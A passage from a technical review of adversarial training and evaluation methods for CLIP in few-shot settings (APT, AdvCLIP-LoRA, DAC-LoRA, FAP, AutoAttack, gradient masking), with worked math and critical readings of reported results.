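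CLBP's much higher scores also depend on how the attack handles the random views. When Liu and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over four random samples at each step, CLBP's 16-shot robust accuracy fell from 57.57% to 19.28% on DTD and from 92.01% to 60.37% on Caltech101. These reduced scores are below FAP's results under PGD-100 (31.33% on DTD and 67.33% on Caltech101).

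## Does it matter which parameters are trained?

A loss can only correct what the trainable parameters can change. Text prompts change the class embeddings that CLIP compares with the image embedding. Image prompts and LoRA matrices in the image encoder can change the image embedding itself, which the attack corrupts.

### What a text prompt can't repair

Let $z$ be the embedding of a cat photograph and $w=g(t_{\text{cat}})-g(t_{\text{fox}})$ the difference between two class embeddings. CLIP prefers "cat" to "fox" when $z\cdot w>0$. An attack shifts the image embedding by some vector $d$, so the answer survives every attack only if

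$$(z+d)\cdot w>0\quad\text{for every shift } d \text{ that the attacker can cause.}$$

Text prompts can change only $w$. Changing $w$ helps if the attacker can move the embedding further in some directions than in others. In a simplified two-dimensional case, cats lie at $(1,1)$ and foxes at $(-1,-1)$, and an attack can change the first coordinate by up to 2 and the second by up to 0.5. With $w=(1,1)$, a cat starts with a score of 2 and the attack can remove 2.5, so it succeeds. Changing the texts so that $w=(0,1)$ makes the classifier robust to this attack, because the cat then starts with a score of 1 and the attack can remove only 0.5.

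Now suppose the attack can change both coordinates by 2. It can then move a cat to $(-1,-1)$, where the foxes are, and no choice of $w$ can separate the two. Ordinary CLIP seems close to this situation, since a change of one step in 255 lowers its average accuracy to 4.26%.

### Adversarial Prompt Tuning

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, trained only the text prompt. They first measured how the wording of a hand-written prompt affects robustness. Averaged over 11 datasets, robust accuracy was 10.55% with "this is a photo of a" before the class name and 8.53% with a string of random letters. Attacks were also up to 3.26 points less effective when computed with a different prompt from the one the model used, so a fair test has to give the attacker the model's own prompt.

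Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), by Li and colleagues, puts $M$ learned 512-dimensional vectors in front of the class name. All classes share these vectors in the unified version, while each class has its own in the class-specific version. Training minimizes the cross-entropy on adversarial images, which is the TeCoA loss with text prompts that are learned rather than fixed. Li and colleagues note that the method could use the TRADES loss instead.

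They considered three ways to make the training images:

- Attack with a fixed prompt, "a photo of a" and the class name. Neither the encoder nor the attack changes during training, so the trainer can compute the adversarial embeddings once and reuse them.
- Attack with the latest learned prompt, so that the perturbations keep up with training.
- Attack the latest prompt while also perturbing its word embeddings.

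The second strategy was much more effective than the first and as effective as the third, which takes more computation, so APT uses the second. The first probably fails because the model learns texts that resist one fixed set of perturbations, while the attacker in the test computes new ones. APT uses three PGD steps in training and 100 in testing.

Li and colleagues compared APT with two other adaptation methods. Adversarial visual prompting (AVP) learns a change to the image's pixels, and partial adversarial fine-tuning (PAFT) replaces the class texts with a trainable linear layer. All the methods used a ViT-B/32 image encoder that TeCoA training had already made robust. The table gives average clean and robust accuracy (%) over 11 datasets at $\epsilon=4/255$, with $M=16$ for APT.

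| Training set | Hand-written texts (no training) | Image pixels (AVP) | Linear layer (PAFT) | Text vectors, unified (APT) | Text vectors, class-specific (APT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image per class | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 images per class | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 images per class | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
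| All images | 33.0 / 10.3 | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

For ImageNet, "all images" means 100 per class. Even a single learned vector raised average clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points over the hand-written texts. The learned vectors make little sense as language; for example, the nearest word to the vector learned for flowers is "wannabe".

The linear layer did badly with one image per class because it must learn each class from that image alone, without the class name. With 16 images, it was 2.7 points more robust than the unified text vectors and about as accurate on clean images. With all the images, the linear layer and the class-specific text vectors both reached about 27% robust accuracy. They set the class weights in very different ways, so the frozen image encoder probably limits both.

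TRADES splits robust error into natural error and boundary error. With 16 images per class, the unified version of APT lowered natural error by 18.1 points compared with hand-written texts but raised boundary error from 22.7% to 30.9%. At $\epsilon=1/255$, it lowered natural error by 21.3 points and raised boundary error from 13.1% to 17.5%. APT's text vectors therefore improve robust accuracy only because the model classifies more images correctly before the attack. Some of these images stay correct under attack because the encoder is already robust.

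Adversarial training of the prompt still matters. Li and colleagues compared their adversarially trained prompts with prompts trained on clean images, using the same robust encoder and 16 images per class. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on every dataset, by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on EuroSAT, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 7.9 points. Averaged over the 11 datasets, robust accuracy rose by 6.9 points and clean accuracy fell by 3.8. By this estimate, about three of the ten points that APT gained over hand-written texts came from ordinary prompt tuning and the other seven from adversarial training.

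When Li and colleagues started from ordinary CLIP, APT, AVP and PAFT did not improve robustness effectively. They attribute this to the small number of trainable parameters, especially in the unified version. But adding parameters on the text side doesn't solve the problem. On ImageNet, class-specific prompts with four vectors per class have about two million parameters. Even with a robust encoder, these prompts reached only 37.18% clean and 9.49% robust accuracy after training on 16 images per class. Hand-written texts reached 39.86% and 10.28%.

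Sharing the text vectors helps when the images change. On ImageNet itself, the linear layer was slightly more robust than unified APT, at 12.90% against 12.33%. On sketches of the same classes, the linear layer fell to 5.05%, below the 7.21% of hand-written texts, while APT reached 8.04%. APT can also classify new classes from their names. After training on ImageNet, it raised average robust accuracy on ten other datasets from 10.4% to 12.1%. Much of that gain came from OxfordPets, which rose from 14.6% to 21.9%, and the other nine datasets gained 1.1 points on average. This training used 100 images per ImageNet class and a single learned vector. Chen and colleagues found that longer APT prompts trained on half of a small dataset's classes can lose robustness on the other half.

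### Training on the image side

Mao and colleagues trained image prompts for ordinary CLIP with the TeCoA loss and got most of the robust accuracy gained by training the whole image encoder. AVP's gains may have been small because it changes only pixels and started from an encoder that was already robust.

But image prompts alone need a lot of data. In Zhou and colleagues' cross-dataset test, image prompts trained on 16 images per ImageNet class had only about half the robust accuracy of those trained on all of ImageNet. FAP, which also learns text vectors, came close to the higher figure with just 16 images per class. The image vectors probably reduce the damage from the attack, while the text vectors quickly fit the classes to the resulting image embeddings.

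LoRA reaches further into the image encoder because it changes the weights themselves, replacing each adapted matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+BA$. At rank 2, adapting the query, key and value matrices in all 12 layers of both encoders would train 184,320 parameters for ViT-B/32, less than half of FAP's 0.42 million. *Identifying Robust Neural Pathways* (2026) introduces AdvMask, which instead learns binary masks that set some of CLIP's parameters to zero and leave the rest at their pretrained values.

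### AdvCLIP-LoRA

Ji et al. (2024) had already combined LoRA with adversarial training in AdvLoRA, which they tested on matching texts with images and videos. Ghiasvand and colleagues brought the combination to few-shot classification with AdvCLIP-LoRA. Their method has neither the clean term nor the smoothness term of TRADES. For a batch of $n$ images, its objective is

$$\min_{A,B}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i+\delta;\,W_0+BA),\,y_i\big).$$

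Each training step first updates $\delta$ by gradient ascent to raise the average loss, then updates $A$ and $B$ by gradient descent to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The perturbation $\delta$ has no index $i$. In the published algorithm, Ghiasvand and colleagues use one perturbation for the whole batch, whereas standard adversarial training computes one for each image. A shared perturbation is a weaker attack, because

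$$\max_{\delta}\frac1n\sum_i L_i(\delta)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\delta_i}L_i(\delta_i).$$

Suppose raising a pixel's value by one unit increases the loss on one image by 3 and decreases it on another by 2. A shared perturbation would raise the value in both images, increasing the average loss by only 0.5. Separate perturbations would raise it in the first image and lower it in the second, increasing the average loss by 2.5. A model trained with a shared perturbation therefore trains against patterns that harm many images at once, but the usual test attacks each image separately. This mismatch is likely to be bigger for larger and more varied batches.

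Ghiasvand and colleagues also prove that the training converges if the loss is smooth and strongly concave in the perturbation. Strong concavity with constant $\mu>0$ means that, for any two perturbations $\delta$ and $\delta'$,

$$L(\delta')\le L(\delta)+\nabla L(\delta)\cdot(\delta'-\delta)-\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta'-\delta\|^2 .$$

If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, it curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak within the budget. Gradient ascent can find this peak, which moves smoothly as $A$ and $B$ change. The worst-case loss therefore has a well-defined gradient with respect to $A$ and $B$, and gradient descent can reach a point where this gradient is close to zero. Without strong concavity, there may be several peaks, and the worst perturbation can jump from one to another after a small update to $A$ and $B$.

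Real classifiers do not satisfy this assumption. Even a linear classifier's cross-entropy is convex in its input, so it can't be strongly concave. CLIP's encoder makes the loss surface more complicated, but gives no reason to expect a single peak. The theorem also can't cover the TRADES smoothness term, because the KL divergence has its minimum at $\delta=0$, inside the budget, where a strongly concave function can't have one. The theorem is best read as a guarantee that an idealised version of the algorithm converges, though it may converge to a model with low accuracy.

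Ghiasvand and colleagues compared AdvCLIP-LoRA with text prompts (APT), image prompts and FAP's prompts in both encoders, using ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on eight datasets. They report that AdvCLIP-LoRA had higher robust accuracy than the prompt methods, without much loss of clean accuracy, in few-shot classification and in base-to-new and cross-dataset tests. If those results hold up, training weights inside the encoders can make up for the lack of a two-term loss, which FAP has and AdvCLIP-LoRA doesn't.

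However, the number of attack steps in training has to suit the amount of data. With one image per class and 100 attack steps, AdvCLIP-LoRA's clean accuracy collapsed. Prompts trained with the TeCoA loss have the same problem and sometimes never learn the classes, because every training image is adversarial.

### DAC-LoRA's loss

Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, addressed this instability by making the training attack weak at first and stronger later. DAC stands for "Dynamic Adversarial Curriculum". The method trains LoRA matrices in both encoders with what Umrajkar calls a "TRADES-inspired" loss:

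$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAC}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big),\qquad \beta=1.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ is a cosine similarity loss, usually $1-\cos(f(x),f(\tilde{x}))$, which is zero when the clean and adversarial image embeddings point in the same direction. Unlike TRADES, this objective computes cross-entropy on the adversarial image instead of the clean one, which makes the first term the TeCoA loss, and its second term compares embeddings instead of class probabilities. The clean image affects training only through the second term, which uses no labels. FAP trains the image features in the opposite direction, because its extra factor rewards the model for moving the same two embeddings apart.

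Replacing KL divergence with cosine similarity also makes the penalty far smaller, because CLIP's low temperature amplifies the KL divergence but not the similarity loss. In the cat example, if the class texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one another, the image embedding needs to rotate only about 4.6 degrees to produce the attacked similarities. The similarity loss would then be 0.003, compared with 1.21 for the KL divergence and 1.32 for the cross-entropy on the adversarial image.

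A real attack may also move the embedding in directions that do not affect the classes, which would increase the similarity loss, but even at a cosine of 0.9 that loss would be only 0.1. With $\beta=1$, DAC-LoRA's loss is therefore likely to behave much like the TeCoA loss alone.

### Measuring how far an attack has got

To control the strength of the attack, Umrajkar uses the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a measure from earlier work on adversarial training by Yisen Wang and colleagues (2019). It estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss. Let $x^k$ be the image after $k$ PGD steps and $g=\nabla_xL(x^k,y)$ the gradient there. For a nearby image $x$, the loss is approximately $L(x^k)+\langle x-x^k,g\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote a dot product. FOSC is the largest increase that this approximation allows within the perturbation budget around the clean image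 $x^0$:

$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-x^k,\,g\rangle .$$

There is no need to search for this maximum. Writing $x-x^k$ as $(x-x^0)+(x^0-x^k)$ gives

$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-x^0,\,g\rangle-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle .$$

The second part doesn't depend on $x$. In the first, each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, so the best choice is $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, which contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$. Adding these contributions gives $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The result is

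$$c(x^k)=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle=\sum_i\big(\epsilon|g_i|-(x_i^k-x_i^0)\,g_i\big).$$

No term in the sum can be negative. For example, if three pixel values have gradient $(2,-1,0.5)$ and $\epsilon=1$, FOSC is 3.5 before any change. If the gradient stayed the same, FOSC would fall to 1.25 after a change of $(1,0,0.5)$ and to zero after a change of $(1,-1,1)$, because each value would then have moved as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss. A low score means the attack has little left to gain, at least according to the gradient at that point.

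But FOSC can also be low because the loss is flat. The cross-entropy gradient contains the factor $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. In the cat example, this factor is 0.018 for the clean image and 0.73 after the attack, about 40 times as large. So when CLIP classifies an image correctly and confidently, FOSC can be low before the attack has had any effect, even though another step or two would reach a much steeper part of the loss.

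### The schedule from weak to strong attacks

DAC-LoRA stops the attack on an image as soon as its FOSC falls below a threshold. At training iteration $t$, the threshold is

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-t\,\frac{c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\Big),$$

with $c_{\max}=0.1$ and $T'$ for the length of the schedule. Training then goes as follows.

1. Compute the current threshold.
2. Attack each image in the batch with PGD, starting at the lowest strength and adding steps until its FOSC is below the threshold or the attack reaches its maximum strength.
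3. Compute the loss from the clean and adversarial images, and update the LoRA matrices.

At first, the attack can stop when the linear estimate of the remaining increase in the loss is as high as 0.1. Halfway through the schedule, this threshold is 0.05. Umrajkar's plots show the average number of PGD steps rising steadily as the threshold falls. Once the threshold reaches zero, FOSC can no longer fall below it, so every attack runs to its maximum strength. DAC-LoRA then trains like a method with a fixed attack, but starts from a model that has already learned from easier images.

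FOSC's weakness on flat losses may help here. Images that the model classifies confidently can pass the early threshold with very little perturbation, so early training may resemble training on clean images. Zhou and colleagues similarly fixed a stalled run on DTD by training on clean images first.

### Four-shot results and the collapse of PGD-LoRA

Umrajkar trained on four images per class from four datasets and compared DAC-LoRA with CLIP-LoRA, which trains only on clean images, and PGD-LoRA, which trains against a PGD attack of fixed strength. DAC-LoRA was trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The paper lists the same DAC-LoRA figures once under a budget of 8/255 and once under 2/255, so it is unclear which budget they belong to.

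| Dataset | Image encoder | CLIP-LoRA (%) | PGD-LoRA (%) | DAC-LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | ViT-B/16 | 95.16 / 29.19 | 82.60 / 61.01 | 94.20 / 72.86 |
| Caltech101 | ViT-B/32 | 93.58 / 41.19 | 82.64 / 58.99 | 91.36 / 71.03 |
| DTD | ViT-B/16 | 63.73 / 6.68 | 37.59 / 19.50 | 55.20 / 31.44 |
| DTD | ViT-B/32 | 60.10 / 10.10 | 36.82 / 17.79 | 47.99 / 29.37 |
| OxfordPets | ViT-B/16 | 80.99 / 10.08 | 4.80 / 3.24 | 81.98 / 44.45 |
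| OxfordPets | ViT-B/32 | 85.36 / 11.78 | 3.05 / 2.92 | 78.33 / 36.77 |
| UCF101 | ViT-B/16 | 80.44 / 4.00 | 1.14 / 1.14 | 71.85 / 37.75 |
| UCF101 | ViT-B/32 | 74.55 / 7.89 | 0.93 / 0.69 | 65.08 / 33.33 |

Compared with CLIP-LoRA, DAC-LoRA raised average robust accuracy by 34 points with ViT-B/16 and 25 with ViT-B/32, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 and 7.7 points respectively. Umrajkar describes the drop in clean accuracy as insignificant, which fits the results on Caltech101 but not on DTD, where the drop was 8.5 points with ViT-B/16 and 12.1 with ViT-B/32.

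With both encoders, PGD-LoRA's clean accuracy was close to chance on OxfordPets (about 2.7% for 37 classes) and UCF101 (about 1% for 101 classes), and the attack lowered it very little. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every image, like the constant classifier in the TRADES theory, would produce this pattern. Too little training is an unlikely cause, because all the models trained for 500 iterations with batches of 128 images, which means each of the 148 OxfordPets training images was used more than 400 times.

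Training DAC-LoRA on 16 images per class instead of four raised the robust accuracies listed under 2/255 by 6 to 10 points. It lowered those listed under 8/255 in seven of eight cases, including from 27.45% to 21.50% on OxfordPets with ViT-B/16. The number of iterations was the same, so each image was used a quarter as often, which may have been too little for the harder attack.

### Does the schedule or the loss explain the difference?

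Umrajkar credits the schedule with keeping training stable. The comparison with PGD-LoRA can't establish this, because the paper doesn't give that baseline's loss, training budget or number of attack steps. PGD-LoRA may lack the similarity term as well as the schedule, and it may have been trained with a larger budget. The ablation varies only DAC-LoRA's budget and number of images, and doesn't test removing individual components.

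The results on Caltech101 and DTD, where PGD-LoRA did train, offer some indirect evidence. Averaged over both datasets and both encoders, DAC-LoRA's clean accuracy was 12.3 points higher than PGD-LoRA's and its robust accuracy 11.9 points higher. Boundary error was about 21% for both, so DAC-LoRA's whole advantage came from classifying clean images better. An easier start to training would produce that kind of improvement, whereas a similarity term is meant to lower boundary error by making the model respond less to the attack. The similarity loss is also so small next to the cross-entropy that it could hardly have prevented a collapse by itself.

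The schedule is therefore the more likely explanation, but a fixed attack of moderate strength might work just as well. AdvCLIP-LoRA, which has no schedule or similarity term, collapsed when trained with a 100-step attack on one image per class. PGD-LoRA's attack may have been too strong for four images per class. Training LoRA with both the schedule and the similarity term, with each alone, and with neither would separate these explanations, if the budget and maximum number of steps stayed the same. This would take only four runs of 500 iterations per dataset.

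## How far can the reported robustness be trusted?

Nearly all the comparisons so far, between losses and between sets of trained parameters, use PGD to measure robustness. PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracies it gives are only upper bounds on the true values.

### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

PGD needs gradients that point towards adversarial examples. Some models have adversarial examples within the perturbation budget but gradients that are zero or misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a model rounds every pixel value down to a multiple of 16 before classifying the image. The rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction and leaves the image unchanged. Yet changing a pixel from 15 to 16 moves its rounded value from 0 to 16, so a tiny perturbation can do more damage than it could without the rounding.

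An attack's steps can also be too small to use its full perturbation budget. For example, twenty steps of 0.1/255 change a pixel value by at most 2/255, which is a quarter of an 8/255 budget.

The loss that the attack raises matters too. In the cat example, CLIP's scores for "cat", "fox" and "car" were 28, 24 and 20 before the attack. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no answers, but it lowers the probability of "fox" to about $e^{-400}$, too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks usually compute with. The computer then rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to exactly zero, and PGD stops. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) avoids this problem. With $z_i$ for the score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

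$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

For the cat photograph this gives $-(28-24)/(28-20)=-0.5$, with or without the factor of 100. It turns positive once a wrong class takes the lead.

Some defences alter the image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed from one random draw $r$ may not help the attacker on the next draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $m$ draws at every step:

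$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x,r)\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x,r_j).$$

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack covers the first three weaknesses by combining four attacks, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR does the same with the DLR loss.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
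- Square uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack is the usual check because its attacks differ enough that one can succeed where another fails, and because researchers don't have to choose a step size, which they might choose badly. Square is especially useful for detecting masked gradients because it doesn't use gradients. PGD does, so it should succeed on more images than Square. If it succeeds on fewer, the gradients are probably misleading.

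### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* showed that training with the TRADES loss can itself mask gradients. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with β = 3 and $\epsilon=8/255$. Training with different random seeds gave two kinds of result.

| Attack | Accuracy, regular run (%) | Accuracy, unstable run (%) |
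|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD-10 | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| APGD-CE | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable run has higher clean accuracy than the regular run. Its robust accuracy is also four points higher under PGD-10, but only half as high under AutoAttack. Choosing the model with the best PGD accuracy would therefore select the less robust one.

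To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained ten models per setting and flagged those whose accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square. The table gives the number flagged at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | 128 images per batch | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

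Low β, small batches and high learning rates all raise the risk. With 128 images per batch, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem for β = 3 but not for β = 1. The number of classes may also matter, since with β = 1 and batches of 256 the problem affected only one of six runs on CIFAR-10. Reducing the learning rate during training did not help at β = 1, where three runs averaged 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

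The researchers explain this as overfitting to the KL attack, with the model settling where gradient-based attacks barely change its predictions but other perturbations still can. In the unstable run they examined, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, which would not happen if the attack were working. The KL term's gradient also spiked in some batches while the clean term's gradient stayed steady. An older method, adversarial logit pairing, also penalised differences between clean and attacked scores, and researchers abandoned it because it masked gradients.

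This doesn't explain why a low β is worse, since a low β gives the KL term less weight. Perhaps a weak penalty lets the model make confident predictions, and training can then reduce the KL term most easily by making harmful perturbations harder for the attack to find.

Their remedy uses FOSC, which DAC-LoRA also uses to schedule its attacks. FOSC estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss, so a high value at the end of an attack means that the attack did not converge. When FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, the trainer does not save that epoch's model and adds Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches. The noise causes large updates that move the model out of the region where its gradients are misleading. The idea came from runs that recovered without intervention, apparently after a difficult batch.

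With the same seeds as the unstable runs, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% in regular runs. However, FOSC can't detect every kind of masking, because it is also low where the loss is flat.

### Does few-shot CLIP training resemble those settings?

FAP shares some of the conditions that caused trouble for TRADES on CIFAR-100. It uses β = 1.5, which its feature-similarity factor can double to 3, so the weight on its smoothness term is in the troublesome range. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100. Few-shot training also tends to use small batches. For example, EuroSAT with one image per class has only ten images. FAP also trains against a two-step attack, which should be easier to overfit than the ten-step attack in the TRADES experiments.

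Other differences lower the risk. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights frozen, so training has less freedom to distort the loss surface. FAP's learning rate is only 0.0035, though a learning rate for prompts is hard to compare with one for a whole network. FAP's training is also much shorter. The instability in the TRADES run began in epoch 102, after the network had processed about five million images. FAP processes 80,000 when it adapts to ImageNet with 16 images per class, and 1,600 when it adapts to EuroSAT.

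Running Square on the adapted models would help settle the question. Zhou and colleagues tested FAP with only two of AutoAttack's attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, reasoning that adversarial prompt tuning does not rely on masked gradients. Square would have tested that assumption. In the unstable TRADES run, accuracy was about 19% under each APGD attack but 12% under Square alone.

### FAP's lead under AutoAttack

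The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets under the two APGD attacks, after training on 16 images per ImageNet class. The first three columns are for prompts trained with the TeCoA loss.

| ε | Image prompts | MaPLe prompts (AdvMaPLe) | Unlinked prompts | FAP | Unlinked prompts, FAP's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 12.52 | 17.40 | 16.98 | 17.41 | 17.77 |
| 2/255 | 5.46 | 14.27 | 13.95 | 14.45 | 15.07 |
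| 4/255 | 1.99 | 9.56 | 9.43 | 10.23 | 10.71 |

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, FAP leads the MaPLe prompts by 0.01 points, ahead on five datasets and behind on six. At 4/255, it leads by 0.67 points and is ahead on eight datasets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that FAP is still the more robust method, but the results at 1/255 support only a tie. They also report no standard deviations for the larger budgets.

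The tie occurred in the cross-dataset test, where FAP had little or no lead under PGD either, so it doesn't undermine FAP's advantage in the base-to-new test. That advantage comes mainly from avoiding failed training runs, and a model that never learned the classes would do badly under any attack.

The stronger attacks lowered robustness. On datasets it had not trained on, FAP's accuracy was about 25% under PGD-100 and about 18% under the two APGD attacks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to APGD's automatic step size. In the regular TRADES run, however, switching from PGD-10 to APGD-CE lowered accuracy by only half a point, while switching to APGD-DLR lowered it by three, so the DLR loss may matter more than the step size.

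Other methods lose more. Fu and colleagues' proxy method, for example, lost about two thirds of its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Because the drop varies so much between methods, a ranking under PGD may not hold under stronger attacks.

### How small is a budget of 1/255?

Most few-shot results for CLIP use $\epsilon=1/255$, while the original TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10 used about 8/255. These limits allow perturbations of similar Euclidean length, because CLIP's images have 150,528 pixel values and CIFAR-10's have 3,072. If an attack changes all $n$ values by $\epsilon$, the perturbation has a length of $\epsilon\sqrt n$, which is 1.52 for CLIP at 1/255 and 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

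Attack budgets can be compared directly when the images are the same size. When the budget rises from 1/255 to 4/255, the level used in the experiments on APT and ADAPT, FAP loses 41% of its average accuracy under the APGD attacks. Its accuracy on OxfordPets falls from 30.19% to 12.27%. The image prompts lose 84% of their average accuracy. A change of 4/255 is 1.6% of the brightness range and still hard to see, so a real attacker has no reason to stop at 1/255. Results at the smaller budget are useful for comparing training methods, but they provide little evidence of security.

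### Two puzzles in the LoRA results

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested AdvCLIP-LoRA, which trains low-rank matrices on adversarial images, against PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The model was less accurate under FGSM on all eight datasets, even though FGSM takes a single step of length ε and should be the weaker attack. After training on 16 images per ImageNet class with four attack steps, its accuracy was 47.42% under FGSM and 50.08% under PGD. On OxfordPets, the gap was 21 points.

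FGSM used ε = 10 and PGD used ε = 2, presumably both on the 0–255 scale, so FGSM could change each pixel value five times as much. That is enough to explain why FGSM did more damage than PGD, which would be a classic sign of masked gradients at equal budgets. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the gradients are masked. Testing for that would require running FGSM and PGD at the same budget, along with Square.

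FGSM accuracy rose sharply on three datasets when training used six attack steps instead of four. With 16 images per class, it went from 32.68% to 66.18% on Food101, from 42.61% to 60.26% on DTD and from 82.14% to 93.12% on Caltech101, while PGD accuracy rose by only three to seven points. The same three datasets also had the largest jumps with one and four images per class. Two extra training steps would probably not help the same datasets most every time, so a change in the test settings, such as a smaller FGSM budget, seems a more likely cause.

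The PGD attack may also be weaker than its budget suggests. With one image per class, CLIP-LoRA, which trains only on clean images, kept 17.21% accuracy on OxfordPets at ε = 2. Zhou and colleagues measured 3.27% for unadapted CLIP at half that budget. The two models use different image encoders and only one is adapted, so the gap could reflect a real difference in robustness. The step size doesn't explain the gap, since 20 steps of 0.25 are more than enough to cover the budget.

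Umrajkar gives two perturbation budgets, 8/255 and 2/255, for the same accuracies in DAC-LoRA's main comparison, so it is unclear which was used in testing. The ablation reports separate, lower accuracies at 8/255, averaging 35.5% with ViT-B/16, compared with 46.6% in the main comparison.

The CLIP-LoRA baseline's four accuracies under attack with ViT-B/16 match those that Ghiasvand and colleagues obtained at ε = 2 to the second decimal. The main comparison therefore almost certainly used 2/255, in which case it is not evidence of robustness at 8/255.

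The two papers' clean accuracies for CLIP-LoRA also match, except on OxfordPets, where Ghiasvand and colleagues list 89.99% and Umrajkar lists 80.99%. If 80.99% is a typing error, DAC-LoRA's one-point gain in clean accuracy on that dataset becomes an eight-point loss, and its average loss over the four datasets with ViT-B/16 rises from 4.3 to 6.5 points.

### Attacking CLBP's random views

CLBP averages its predictions over 32 randomly altered views of each image, so a fair attack has to target the average. Liu and colleagues give their attacker access to the whole method and explain how gradients pass through the averaged prediction. They also run EOT attacks without a fixed random seed for the views. The table compares these attacks with their ordinary PGD tests at 1/255.

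| Dataset | CLBP trained on | Ordinary PGD (%) | EOT, 1 sample per step (%) | EOT, 4 samples per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | ImageNet | 38.95 | 34.28 | 28.72 |
| DTD | 16 images per class of DTD | 57.57 | 22.93 | 19.28 |
| Caltech101 | ImageNet | 86.94 | 79.55 | 73.14 |
| Caltech101 | 16 images per class of Caltech101 | 92.01 | 68.64 | 60.37 |

Averaging over samples explains only a small part of the drop. For the model trained on DTD, accuracy fell by 35 points when the attack used one sample per step, and by less than four more points when it used four. But an attack with one sample per step does no averaging, so it should be about as strong as ordinary PGD on the same random model, since both ran for 100 steps at the same budget.

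This model even kept 47.34% accuracy under the ordinary attack at 4/255, twice what it kept under the one-sample attack at 1/255. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The ordinary attack may have used views fixed by a random seed and found perturbations that worked only on those views.

The stronger attack also reverses a conclusion about few-shot training. Training on 16 images per class of DTD gives 19 points more robust accuracy than training on ImageNet under ordinary PGD, but nine points less under the four-sample attack. The same reversal occurs on Caltech101. Few-shot training may have taught CLBP to resist ordinary PGD more than perturbations in general.

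Robust accuracy also fell with eight attack restarts, from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on OxfordPets. If an image counts as robust only when the model classifies it correctly on every restart, part of this drop is due to chance. A model that classifies an attacked image correctly 95% of the time gets it right eight times in a row only 66% of the time, though an attacker who can keep trying can still exploit those errors.

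The AutoAttack results don't settle how far the reported robustness can be trusted, because Liu and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, ran only the two APGD attacks. Under these attacks, what appears from its clean accuracy to be the ImageNet-trained model had 38.95% accuracy on DTD. That is exactly its accuracy under ordinary PGD and ten points more than under four-sample EOT. Still, Liu and colleagues' 2026 evaluation is more thorough than most in the field, and the problems are visible only because they published the extra tests.

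### Tests to demand

A reader can check most claims of robustness by looking for a few results:

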